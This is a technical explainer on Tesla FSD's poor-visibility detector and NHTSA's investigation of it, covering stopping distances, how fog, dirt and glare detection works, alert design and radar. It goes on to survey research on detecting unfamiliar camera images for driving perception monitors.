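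Tesla told NHTSA that its update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it at the time. This is a weaker claim than preventing three crashes, since an earlier alert helps only if the driver has time to respond. Three in nine also isn't the update's success rate, because NHTSA selected incidents that ended in a crash, which leaves out any cases where either version of the detector warned a driver who then took over safely. Still, by Tesla's estimate, the update would have made no difference in the other six incidents, and NHTSA is concerned about both versions.

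The true number of crashes may be higher. Tesla said that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Outsiders can check little of this because Tesla has asked the agency to keep marked parts of its submissions confidential, covering 22 incidents in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) and eight in a similar request in March 2026. Nobody has published a crash rate for poor visibility. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but calculating a rate would also require knowing how many of those miles were driven in fog, dust or glare.

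### Four failures with different remedies

A crash in poor visibility can involve several failures, and the public evidence for them is uneven.

| Failure | What NHTSA reports | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The software detects no degradation | This happened in some of the crashes | More training examples, or a lower threshold |
| The software detects it too late | Some alerts came only immediately before the crash | Faster detection, or prediction from the conditions ahead |
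| The alert is too weak for the driver to notice | No finding, but NHTSA has asked about the alert's design | A sound, or a more prominent display |
| FSD misses the vehicle ahead | FSD lost or never detected it in every additional crash that Tesla's responses revealed | Better image processing, or another kind of sensor |

Missing the vehicle ahead is a failure of the driving software, whereas the other three failures concern the detector and its alert. The detector exists because cameras will sometimes miss things. If the detector identifies fog early and the driver takes over, FSD can miss a stopped car without causing an accident. A missed alert is also harmless if FSD can still track the car through thin fog. The crashes happened because both failed and the driver did not intervene in time. NHTSA thinks drivers may not have known that FSD could not handle the conditions, or that they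 were responsible for intervening.

An engineer who knows only that a crash happened in glare can't choose among these remedies, because lowering the detector's threshold won't help a driver who never noticed the alert, and making the alert louder won't help if the software never raises it.

### How far a car travels during a warning

At 30 metres per second (108 kilometres or 67 miles an hour), every second of delay costs 30 metres. Suppose that a driver takes 1.5 seconds to start braking and the car then slows by 7 metres per second every second. The car covers 45 metres before the brakes act and another

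30² / (2 × 7) ≈ 64 metres

while it stops, or 109 metres in all. To avoid hitting a stationary vehicle, the driver needs a warning at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach it. A driver who has been looking at a phone and takes 2.5 seconds to respond needs 4.6 seconds.

The table gives the speed at impact for both drivers, with the same braking.

| Warning before reaching the obstacle | Distance to the obstacle | Driver reacts in 1.5 s | Driver reacts in 2.5 s |
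|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 30 m | Hits it at 108 km/h | Hits it at 108 km/h |
| 2 s | 60 m | Hits it at 95 km/h | Hits it at 108 km/h |
| 3 s | 90 m | Hits it at 59 km/h | Hits it at 95 km/h |
| 4 s | 120 m | Stops 11 m short | Hits it at 59 km/h |
| 5 s | 150 m | Stops 41 m short | Stops 11 m short |

An alert one second before impact is too late to help, so it counts as a missed detection even though a log would record that the detector had worked.

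The detector also has to warn the driver when the car enters fog, before any obstacle is visible. If visibility is only 100 metres, even the quicker driver will see a stationary vehicle 9 metres too late to stop. Alternatively, the car can slow down. With 50 metres of visibility, the quicker driver can stop in time from about 18 metres per second (65 kilometres an hour).

Slowing has another advantage over only handing control to the driver, because fog and low sun impair human eyes as well as cameras. The cameras and the driver who serves as their fallback can therefore fail together, which is a common-cause failure. A driver may still do better than the cameras by using a sun visor or remembering a queue ahead. But an alert at full speed in dense fog can leave the driver with no safe choice.

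### How software recognises dirt, fog and glare

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, so the detector doesn't need to flag every dark or wet road. Wipers can clear ordinary rain, headlights can light a dark road, and a change of exposure can compensate for some bright lights. ISO 21448 treats most of the remaining conditions as performance limitations. Dirt, fog and glare each change an image in a different way.

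#### Dirt and snow on the camera

Mud on a camera's window is too close to the lens to be in focus, so it appears as a blurred patch that stays in place while the rest of the picture moves. Software can divide the picture into tiles and measure how much each tile's brightness varies over a few seconds. On a scale from 0 to 255, a tile showing passing road might vary by 30 and a tile covered by mud by 3.

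A cloudless sky also varies little, and nothing moves in a parked car's view, so engineers can add a measure of sharpness or check whether two cameras with overlapping views show the same thing. They can also train a neural network to classify each tile of an image as clean or blocked, using a large set of pictures in which people have marked the dirty areas. The software then raises an alarm if too many tiles score above a threshold, perhaps giving more weight to those that cover the road ahead. The network can recognise snow on a parked car's camera, but only if the training pictures included snow that looked similar.

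Tesla had to repair a similar blockage detector in Actually Smart Summon, which moves a car through a car park while its owner controls it from a phone. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) describes two crashes in which snow partly or fully covered the forward cameras. The software did not detect the blockage, and each car hit an empty parked vehicle. The owners could see the obstructed view on their phones, but neither stopped the car.

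Tesla released two updates with better blockage detection on 15 January 2025. Two more followed before the end of the month to reduce missed detections caused by snow or condensation, which suggests the first two still missed too many blockages. NHTSA closed the case in April 2026 because the incidents were rare and minor. It published no detection rates from before or after the updates. Summon is also an easier setting than a motorway. The snow is often there before the trip starts, so the car can refuse to move, and a car at walking pace can stop within a metre or two.

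#### Fog and dust

Fog reduces contrast, the difference in brightness between an object and its background. The fraction of contrast that remains after a distance *d* through fog is exp(−σ*d*), where σ is the same coefficient that determines a lidar's loss. When visibility is 100 metres, an object 50 metres away keeps 14 per cent of its contrast in a camera image.

Software can turn this into an estimate of visibility by comparing similar things at different distances. Suppose that a lane marking 30 metres away has 46 per cent of the contrast of one 10 metres away. Then

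exp(−20σ) = 0.46, so σ ≈ 0.039 per metre,

and visibility is 3.912/σ, or about 100 metres. The car can compare this with its stopping distance, so the alarm threshold follows from its speed instead of an arbitrary score. Worn paint on the farther marking would look like fog, however, and the software would need several markings to rule that out. Dust can defeat the method because it often comes in a thick, uneven cloud. A car may go from a clear view to none within a second, with no markings left to compare.

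#### Glare

Strong light can saturate a camera's pixels, driving them to their maximum value. The simplest glare detector counts saturated pixels and checks whether they cover the part of the image where the road should be. It works quickly, but only once the sun is in view. Software can also calculate the sun's direction from the time and the car's position and compare it with the road on the map, so it could warn of glare before the car comes over a hill into low sun. This calculation doesn't account for clouds, so it would cause false alarms on overcast evenings. It would also miss glare from a wet road or oncoming headlights.

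### The evidence NHTSA wants

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests, many in several parts, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The document contains no findings, but its questions are a good list of what anyone would need to know before relying on a visibility detector.

NHTSA asks about two versions, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", apparently the older and newer detectors. For each, it requests the number of images used for training, validation and testing, the number that show fog, glare or airborne dust, and ten randomly chosen examples of each condition that should trigger the detector. It also requests counts of correct alarms, false alarms, missed detections and correct non-detections, as well as the detector's threshold and the reasons for any change to it.

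Detection rates should be reported separately for each condition because an overall score can hide poor performance in one of them. For example, suppose a test has 6,000 pictures of fog, 3,900 of glare and 100 of dust. A detector that catches 95 per cent of the fog, 90 per cent of the glare and 20 per cent of the dust scores 92 per cent overall, even though it misses 80 of the 100 dust pictures. A small sample can also make a detector look better than it is. If it catches all of 30 independent dust examples, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Thirty pictures of the same dust cloud from a single drive would be much weaker evidence because they are not independent.

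Counting pictures also doesn't show how late a detector raises the alarm. If glare lasts ten seconds and the camera takes ten pictures a second, a detector that misses 30 of the 100 pictures scores 70 per cent, whether the misses are scattered or all at the start. Scattered misses hardly delay the alarm, but missing the first 30 pictures delays it by three seconds, during which a car at motorway speed travels 90 metres.

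NHTSA therefore asks how long each step takes. It wants the time from when an obscurity first comes into view until the software recognises it, from recognition to the decision to keep driving or disengage, from recognition to any alert, and from the alert to disengagement. It also asks whether the car brakes or steers at or before disengagement and, for each crash, how much time passed between the last visibility alert and the impact. The answers would distinguish slow detection from a slow decision after prompt detection, which look the same to the driver.

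Another request is about the conditions that the system cannot recognise at all. This request is the hardest to answer, because a detector's alarm records don't include what it missed. Tesla would have to look elsewhere, for example at recordings from before drivers suddenly intervened, at crashes, or at tests in artificial fog. The letter also asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Engineers could use those distances to set a measurable goal for the detector, which is to raise an alarm before the detection distance falls below the stopping distance.

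Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, but not for the questions on training data, thresholds, delays and unrecognised conditions. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash on 13 October, still treats the investigation as open, and news coverage up to mid-November mentions no published reply, recall or closure.

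### False braking and the pressure to raise thresholds

One of the requests with a later deadline covers false alarms. NHTSA asks about every change since April 2023 that reduced false detections related to poor visibility and the braking or slowing they caused. For each change, it asks for the method, such as a new threshold or better labels, and any effect on missed detections.

Tesla might want fewer false alarms because its cars have a history of braking unexpectedly. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022, with about 25,900 reports excluding duplicates. Drivers typically complained that the car lost 10 to 20 miles an hour within one to three seconds on a fast road with nothing ahead, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. That is a deceleration of 1.5 to 8.9 metres per second squared, and the upper figure is close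 to an emergency stop.

NHTSA identified no collisions and closed that case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action. Tesla had released software changes in February and March 2022, and reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The agency notes that some of the data matched the move from radar and cameras to cameras alone, but that complaints also rose around a recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage, so the timing doesn't prove that removing radar was the cause.

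Shadows and strong sun could plausibly cause either a false visibility alarm or braking for a phantom obstacle, though these are different errors. Even rare errors of either kind add up across a large fleet. If each of the 3.2 million vehicles in the visibility case slowed for no reason once a month, there would be more than 100,000 false slowdowns a day. Drivers complain about false slowdowns, whereas an alarm that fails to sound in fog usually goes unnoticed unless there is a crash. A company that adjusts its thresholds in response to complaints will therefore tend to miss more cases of poor visibility. Nothing public shows that Tesla did this, but the before-and-after counts that NHTSA has requested could show whether it did.

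### A yellow alert without a chime

In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks why Tesla made the change and whether it studied the effect on drivers' ability to recognise the need to intervene. NHTSA also asks for the size, position, loudness and duration of every alert, the confidence value that triggers it, and whether a driver can swipe it away.

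A driver who is looking elsewhere can hear a chime but won't see a silent message until they next glance at the screen. If they glance at it every eight seconds, the average delay is four seconds, and a car at 30 metres per second travels 120 metres in that time. This is longer than the quicker driver's whole stopping distance in the earlier example, so a silent message could leave the driver too little time even if the detector responded instantly.

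A quieter alert may be justified. If the chime often sounded in harmless conditions, drivers could have learned to ignore it, much as some airline pilots say they may stop trusting terrain warnings after repeated false ones. Tesla could instead keep the yellow message for mild degradation and use a red one with a chime only when visibility is shorter than the stopping distance. The detector would then have to estimate how poor the view is, not only recognise that it is poor.

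What drivers believe about the system also affects how quickly they respond. The letter lists 15 public claims by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate and whether it implies more capability than FSD has. In reply to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". A footnote on Tesla's website says that drivers must actively supervise, but a driver who believes Musk's statement has little reason to prepare to take over when glare hides the road.

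### What counting photons could and could not recover

Tesla says it has largely solved the problem of glare at its source. In its document closing the preliminary evaluation, NHTSA reports that Tesla claimed, including on an April 2025 earnings call, to have developed a breakthrough "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates the degradation glare causes. The agency has asked Tesla for a technical description, test results, a list of the vehicles that have the capability, and an assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash.

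The phrase may mean that the neural network works from the image sensor's raw values instead of a finished picture. This could help by preserving differences in brightness that image processing may remove. For example, a sensor might record 3,900 for a patch of road and 3,960 for the bumper beside it, on a scale that ends at 4,095. An image processor that compresses the scale to 256 steps may turn both into 255, the brightest white, making the bumper indistinguishable from the road.

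Camera data can't preserve a difference that the sensor never recorded. Suppose that a dark car sends 1,000 photons to a pixel and the road beside it sends 1,200. Each count varies randomly by about its square root, so the random error in the difference is √(1,000 + 1,200) ≈ 47, and the difference of 200 stands out clearly. Now suppose that scattered sunlight adds 20,000 photons to each pixel. The difference is still 200, but the random error rises to about 205, so a single pair of pixels no longer reveals the car. Averaging over 100 pixels on each side reduces the error to about 20 and makes the car detectable again. If each pixel can hold only 15,000 photons, however, both read 15,000 and averaging can't recover the difference. A shorter exposure would keep the pixels below that limit but would also collect less light from the car.

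Working from raw values could therefore extend the range of glare in which FSD can see, but "eliminates" seems too strong. The claim, as NHTSA reports it, also covers only glare, not fog or dust. Changing the camera data can also disrupt the degradation detector, since a threshold chosen for processed images may be wrong for raw values. NHTSA has asked whether Tesla adjusted its thresholds for this reason.

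Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reports that Tesla also changed cameras on older vehicles and continues to work with regulators.

### The case for radar

Musk switched radar off because, he said, it made perception worse. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes him as writing that "radar actually reduced SNR" (the signal-to-noise ratio) because the cameras had become so good. He added that people drive with their eyes, so cameras and neural networks should be enough. Newsday reports that he has also dismissed lidar as unnecessary, though other developers of autonomous vehicles use it alongside cameras.

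The objection about noise is partly valid. A radar receives echoes from bridges, signs and parked cars. If its angular resolution is 2 degrees, it can't distinguish objects 100 metres away that are less than about 3.5 metres apart, roughly the width of a motorway lane. It may therefore be unable to tell whether a stationary object is in the lane or beside it, and a car that brakes for every such echo will sometimes brake when its lane is clear. A camera can often judge this better in clear weather.

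A sensor's average contribution across all weather is a poor guide to what it contributes in fog. Car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet, so they pass through fog with little loss. Jalopnik argues that neither radar nor lidar suffers much in the conditions where Tesla's cameras fail. Lidar does cope well with glare, but fog and dense dust impair it considerably.

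Radar could also improve the detector, even if engineers didn't trust it enough to trigger emergency braking. If the radar tracked a moving vehicle that the cameras didn't show, the car could raise a visibility alarm or slow gently. FSD lost this check when Tesla stopped using radar, and its detector now has to rely on the camera images alone. Radar would probably have helped most in the crashes where FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead. It's less certain that radar would have helped in the Arizona crash, because a person standing near stopped vehicles returns a weak echo among much stronger ones.

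Tesla may have studied the question itself. In response to NHTSA's first request for information, it provided an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers the document particularly relevant to changes in the detector and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras, and has asked for the messages, test records and technical reports behind it. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) interprets the request for these records as a sign that the decision to remove radar is now under investigation. The document's contents are not public, and the title doesn't show whether its writers were recommending radar, describing old results or arguing against radar.

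## General detectors of unfamiliar camera images

Tesla built its detector for conditions its engineers knew about, such as fog and glare. A general detector learns from normal images instead, so it might also catch something nobody thought of, such as a sofa in the road. But engineers have to decide how to measure how much two street scenes differ.

In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) built 95 detectors of unfamiliar camera images by pairing each of 19 neural networks with each of five statistical methods, and tested them on street scenes.

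### From a picture to an alarm

The detectors check the camera image without access to the inner workings of the car's perception network, which a supplier may keep secret. They work in four steps.

A *vision foundation model*, a large neural network trained on a broad collection of images, first turns each normal picture into a list of numbers called *features*. The study used four families of these models. CLIP learned to match 400 million pictures with their captions, DINO and DINOv2 learned from pictures without labels, and Grounding DINO learned to find objects from written descriptions. One version of Grounding DINO produces 768 features per picture. Pictures with similar content tend to have similar features, so the features of dry streets are close to each other and some distance from those of snowy streets.

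The software then fits a statistical model to the features of the normal pictures. In most of the tests, these pictures came from Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes that the perception network had also been trained on. For each new picture, the software calculates the features and uses the model to score how common they are among the normal pictures.

The last step is to set a threshold. Keser and colleagues call their method unsupervised because they train the statistical model only on normal pictures, but they chose the threshold using a few normal and a few unfamiliar ones. An engineer could also use normal pictures alone and set the threshold so that, say, 95 per cent of them pass. Conformal prediction, a related procedure, guarantees the false-alarm rate under certain assumptions.

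### Confidence, distance, density and reconstruction

The simplest scores come from a classifier's own confidence. A classifier gives each class *k* a raw number *z*(*k*), and the *softmax* formula turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*(*k*) = exp(*z*(*k*)) / Σ exp(*z*(*j*)),

where the sum runs over all classes *j*. The novelty score is 1 minus the largest probability. Suppose that a classifier knows only trucks and cars, and that a picture of a dog gets 5 for truck and 1 for car. The probability of a truck is then e⁵/(e⁵ + e¹) ≈ 0.98, so the dog looks like a very ordinary truck.

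Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this error has no simple fix. Confidence measures how sure the classifier is about which known class to choose, not whether any of them is right. In their tests of 14 image classifiers, confidence thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of normal pictures also accepted more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones on average. Confidence scores can also wrongly flag a normal picture that contains objects from several classes, because the classifier may be unsure which class to choose.

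Distance scores compare features instead. The *Mahalanobis distance* uses the same formula as the chi-square test in a lander's Kalman filter:

*d*² = (*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*),

where *f* holds the new picture's features, *μ* is the average for normal pictures, and the covariance matrix Σ describes how much the features normally vary. With several classes, the software takes the distance to the nearest class average. Suppose there are two unrelated features with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A picture that is 3 units from the average in the first feature has *d*² = 3²/2² = 2.25, but one that is only 1.5 units away in the second has *d*² = 1.5²/0.5² = 9. The picture closer to the average is the more unusual one, because the second feature hardly varies.

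A density model can describe more complicated shapes than one cloud around an average. A *Gaussian mixture* adds up several clouds,

*p*(*f*) = Σ *π*(*k*) *N*(*f*; *μ*(*k*), Σ(*k*)),

where *N* is the normal distribution and *π*(*k*) is the share of pictures in cloud *k*. One cloud might hold narrow streets and another wide avenues. A *normalizing flow* learns a reversible function *g* that reshapes the features into a standard normal distribution. The density of the original features is then

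*p*(*f*) = *N*(*g*(*f*); 0, *I*) × |det *J*(*f*)|,

where the last term corrects for how much *g* stretches or squeezes the space around *f*.

Reconstruction scores use an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and then tries to rebuild the picture from it. The score is the average squared difference between the *n* original pixel values *x* and the rebuilt values *x̂*:

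(1/*n*) Σ (*x*(*i*) − *x̂*(*i*))².

An autoencoder trained on clear streets should reconstruct a strange object badly and so give it a high anomaly score. But it may reconstruct dense fog very well, because a nearly uniform grey picture is easy to compress. Keser and colleagues also trained autoencoders, but fed the compressed codes into their density models instead of scoring the reconstruction error. With a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of normal pictures, every autoencoder version also accepted more than half of the unfamiliar ones.

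### What AUROC and FPR95 measure

Researchers usually report two numbers for such a detector. One is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 1 means the scores separate the two groups completely, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

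The *FPR95*, the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95 per cent, describes a detector's performance at a single threshold. In this research, a "positive" is usually a normal picture. The threshold lets 95 per cent of normal pictures through, and the FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar pictures that also get through. This is the missed-detection rate when the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent. Other authors treat the anomaly as the positive, so their FPR95 is the false-alarm rate when the detector catches 95 per cent of anomalies. An engineer has to check which convention a paper uses before comparing figures.

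A detector can have a good AUROC but a poor FPR95. On pictures with artificially inserted objects, the largest ResNet-based CLIP network reached an AUROC of 0.94 with a Gaussian mixture, yet at the threshold that accepts 95 per cent of normal pictures, it also accepted 53 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. Most of these scored as more unusual than most normal pictures, but still fell below the threshold.

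### Results for new objects and changed conditions

The strongest detector combined a version of Grounding DINO with a normalizing flow. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images it missed at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Semantic shifts are new objects, and covariate shifts are changes in weather, light or the lens.

| Type of shift | Test pictures | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Real obstacles on German roads | 16% |
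| Semantic | Objects inserted by image-generating software | 2% |
| Covariate | Light synthetic fog | 36% |
| Covariate | Dense synthetic fog | 0% |
| Covariate | Synthetic lens flare | 5% |
| Covariate | Synthetic raindrops on the lens | 0–2% |
| Covariate | Real fog | 8% |
| Covariate | Real night scenes | 2% |
| Covariate | Real rain, mostly seen as wet roads | 35% |
| Covariate | Real snow | 4% |
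| Both | Indian streets | 0% |
| Both | Unusual obstacles in varied conditions | 0% |

The two results for rain differ because raindrops on the lens distort the whole picture, while a wet road after a shower looks much like a dry one. This is encouraging for detecting sensor anomalies, since drops, flare and dirt act on the lens. But the tests did not include dead pixels, garbled colours or a cracked lens.

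As baselines, Keser and colleagues used seven existing scores calculated from a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. One of them, Energy, combines the network's raw outputs and had an AUROC of about 0.5 on all four sets of pictures. Another, GradNorm, uses the network's gradients (how strongly its output would respond to small changes in its parameters). It missed only 6 per cent of the dense fog and none of the synthetic raindrops, which is close to the best detector's results. But it missed 43 per cent of the real obstacles and 94 per cent of the inserted objects. A team that had tested GradNorm only on weather could have concluded that it was an excellent general detector.

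The foundation models' broad training seems to help most with new objects. The winner missed 16 per cent of the real obstacles, while the same type of network trained only on ImageNet's labelled photographs missed 44 per cent. The advantage is less consistent for weather. With a Gaussian mixture, a smaller network, ResNet-50, missed 28 per cent of the dense fog after ImageNet training and 47 per cent after CLIP's training.

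These results probably overstate the winning detector's performance somewhat, because it was the best of 95 on these test sets and small design changes had large effects. With the same Grounding DINO features, a detector that compared each picture with the average normal picture missed 82 per cent of the inserted objects, while the flow missed 2 per cent. An engineer who had to choose before seeing the results could easily have picked a much worse combination. The software that inserted the objects may also have left traces that a real sofa in the road would not.

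Speed is less of an obstacle. On a data-centre graphics processor, the winning network encoded about 16 full-resolution pictures a second, and the fastest CLIP network encoded 64. If a car's computer is too slow, Keser and colleagues suggest checking only every *n*th picture or shrinking the pictures.

### 1,800 false alarms an hour

The figures in the table assume that the detector rejects 5 per cent of normal pictures. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, so if the software judges each picture alone, it rejects

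36,000 × 0.05 = 1,800

normal pictures an hour. To get down to one an hour, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.003 per cent. It takes a lot of data to verify such a rate. If a detector raises no false alarm on 500 independent normal pictures, its true rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, which is over 200 an hour.

Averaging the scores over time can help, and how much depends on how similar successive scores are. Suppose that normal scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent puts the threshold 1.645*σ* above the average. The variance of the mean of *n* scores is

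*σ*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*,

where *ρ* is the correlation between any two scores in the group.

If the scores are independent, *ρ* is 0, and the mean of ten scores has a standard deviation of only 0.32*σ*. The same threshold is then 5.2 standard deviations away, so with one decision a second, a false alarm would occur about once in 2,800 hours of driving. But pictures taken a tenth of a second apart show almost the same street. If *ρ* is 0.9, the standard deviation falls only to 0.95*σ*, and averaging helps little in this case, giving about 150 false alarms an hour compared with 180 from judging one picture a second without averaging.

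The 1,800 rejected pictures may also be consecutive, as in a three-minute drive through an unfamiliar tunnel. A driver would experience them as one alarm, and the remedy is to add pictures of tunnels to the set of normal pictures.

Averaging also delays real alarms. If a strange scene raises every score by 3*σ*, the mean of the last ten pictures typically crosses the threshold after six pictures of the scene, or 0.6 seconds. An object visible in only three pictures raises the mean by 0.9*σ* and usually goes undetected. Keser and colleagues scored their pictures one at a time, so their results don't show which of these cases is closest to a real drive.

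### Why every detector needs assumptions about anomalies

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proved that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which anomalies are relevant. So better networks and more data will not produce a detector that works for every anomaly.

A detector that accepts 95 per cent of normal pictures will miss any anomaly that produces only pictures from the accepted group. Changing the detector changes which pictures it accepts, but there is always another anomaly that produces only those. A frozen camera comes close to being such an anomaly, because it keeps sending its last good picture. Over many such failures, any score computed from one picture at a time has an AUROC of about 0.5. Checking that two successive pictures differ would catch the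 fault at once, but an engineer would have to think of frozen cameras before adding that check.

Density models can assign higher probability to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, report that a flow trained on pictures of clothing assigned higher probability to handwritten digits than to clothing. They found that flows learn how neighbouring pixels relate more than what a picture shows. Keser and colleagues avoid part of this problem by applying their flow to features instead of pixels.

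Researchers disagree about how far better estimates would help. Zhang and colleagues blame such failures on models that estimate the probabilities wrongly. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a perfect estimate would not be enough, because a density depends on how the data are represented. Suppose the brightness *x* of normal pictures lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2*x*, so bright pictures are more common. A dark picture with *x* = 0.2 has a density of 0.4 and a bright one with *x* = 0.8 has 1.6, so the dark one looks more unusual. If the camera stores *y* = *x*³ instead, the new density is the old one divided by the slope 3*x*², which is 3.3 for the dark picture and 0.83 for the bright one. The bright picture now looks more unusual, although both pictures contain the same information as before.

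Li and colleagues show that the probability that a picture is anomalous depends, by Bayes' rule, on the ratio *p*(*x* | anomaly)/*p*(*x*), and that a model of normal data supplies only the denominator. In their example, normal values follow a normal distribution around 0 and anomalies follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the normal data gives −2 and 2 the same anomaly score, although anomalies are common near 2 and very rare near −2. Its AUROC works out at 0.86. Scoring larger values as more anomalous gives 0.92, but this requires knowing on which side of the normal values the anomalies lie.

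The same difficulty appears with real pictures. Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that best revealed one set of unfamiliar pictures. This improved detection of that set but worsened detection of other sets. Larger models reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) use learning theory to study the problem in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They call a task learnable if some algorithm, given enough training data, can get arbitrarily close to the best result its type of model can achieve. Ordinary classification can be learnable for every possible distribution of data, as long as the training and test data come from the same one. An extended version from 2024, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, shows that detecting unfamiliar data, by contrast, is learnable only under special conditions on both the data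 and the models.

Fang and colleagues point out that the conditions behind some of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and they give other conditions under which detection is learnable. Their results are therefore less discouraging than the proof that no method can guarantee better results than chance. One difficulty is overlap between normal and anomalous pictures. If the normal pictures include light mist and the anomalies include light fog, some pictures could belong to either group, and no amount of training will sort them all correctly. For a camera that works indoors under constant light, the two groups may hardly overlap.

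Engineers who use a general detector therefore still decide which anomalies matter, but they do so less visibly, when they choose the normal images, the features and the anomaly score. If they use Grounding DINO, for example, they assume that anything that endangers the car will change the features the network learned for finding objects.

### Unfamiliar pictures and wrong answers

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, make a more basic objection. In their view, a monitor should reject pictures that the perception network gets wrong, and novelty is only a stand-in for that. They define the *model scope* as the set of inputs on which a network *f* gives the correct answer Ω(*x*):

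*D*(*f*) = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)}.

A perfect monitor accepts all the pictures that the network handles correctly, and only those. A perfect novelty detector also rejects unfamiliar pictures that the network handles correctly, which makes the system less available, and accepts familiar pictures that the network gets wrong, which makes the system less safe.

In one example, a network classified small pictures of animals and vehicles. It classified 93.7 per cent of the originals correctly, 80.4 per cent after brightening by a factor of 2, and 55.2 per cent after brightening by a factor of 3. It isn't obvious how much brightening makes a picture "unfamiliar". Suppose that a test has 1,000 originals and 1,000 pictures brightened by a factor of 3, and that a perfect novelty detector rejects all the brightened pictures and none of the originals. The network gets 63 originals and 448 brightened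 pictures wrong. The detector catches 448 of these 511 errors, or 88 per cent, but also rejects 552 pictures that the network classified correctly.

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar pictures on 27 sets of such pictures, with two networks each. Even when the unfamiliar pictures showed entirely new classes, which the network could not classify correctly, the detector typically missed more than 7 per cent of all the network's errors. It did worse with altered pictures and deliberate attacks. They also compared six real monitors and found that the best at detecting unfamiliar pictures were not always the best at detecting errors.

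Their approach has since gained support. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), which studies how to choose a monitor's threshold, counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the inputs are familiar. *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots* (2024) trains one network to predict when another will be wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adopts the distinction for landing an aircraft by camera and considers novelty at best a rough proxy for error. It describes the model scope as the inputs on which a network is acceptably accurate. This suits landing better than a strict right or wrong, because a network's estimate of a runway's position is always slightly off.

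The driving study supports both sides. Keser and colleagues used their best detector to rank pictures of Indian streets by familiarity, then tested how well perception networks trained on German streets labelled them. They scored each network by the overlap between the labelled and true regions, divided by the regions' combined area and averaged over classes. One network's score rose from 44 per cent on all the pictures to 49 per cent on the most familiar quarter. Novelty therefore predicted errors, even though the detector used no information about the network. But this improvement required discarding three quarters of the pictures. At the threshold used in the table, the detector would have rejected practically every Indian picture, including those in which that network labelled most of the road correctly.

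The argument for detecting novelty anyway is that nobody can collect errors on inputs that nobody has foreseen. A network that predicts errors has to learn from examples of errors, and it may be as wrong about a new kind of picture as the network it monitors. Keser and colleagues give this as a reason to avoid methods that need examples of the expected shifts. Li and colleagues criticise novelty scores, but one of their experiments supports this argument. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then correctly put bottles and cans under "anything else", but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. They note that in driving, the unfamiliar inputs are different every time.

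This reply is strong against monitors that learn from recorded errors but weaker against Guérin and colleagues, whose six monitors all learned only from the original training data, as novelty detectors do. Guérin and colleagues mainly want to change how researchers test monitors. Unforeseen inputs are missing from every test, including tests of novelty detection, so their absence is no reason to prefer one test over the other. Where labelled pictures of fog, obstacles or foreign streets exist, it makes sense to count the network errors a monitor catches and the correct answers it discards.

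Some anomalies are worth detecting even before they cause errors. If mud covers a corner of the lens that shows only sky, the perception network may still label everything on the road correctly. A monitor that predicts errors perfectly would not raise an alarm until the mud spread to the part of the lens that shows the road. A novelty detector might raise the alarm earlier, in time for the car to wash the lens.

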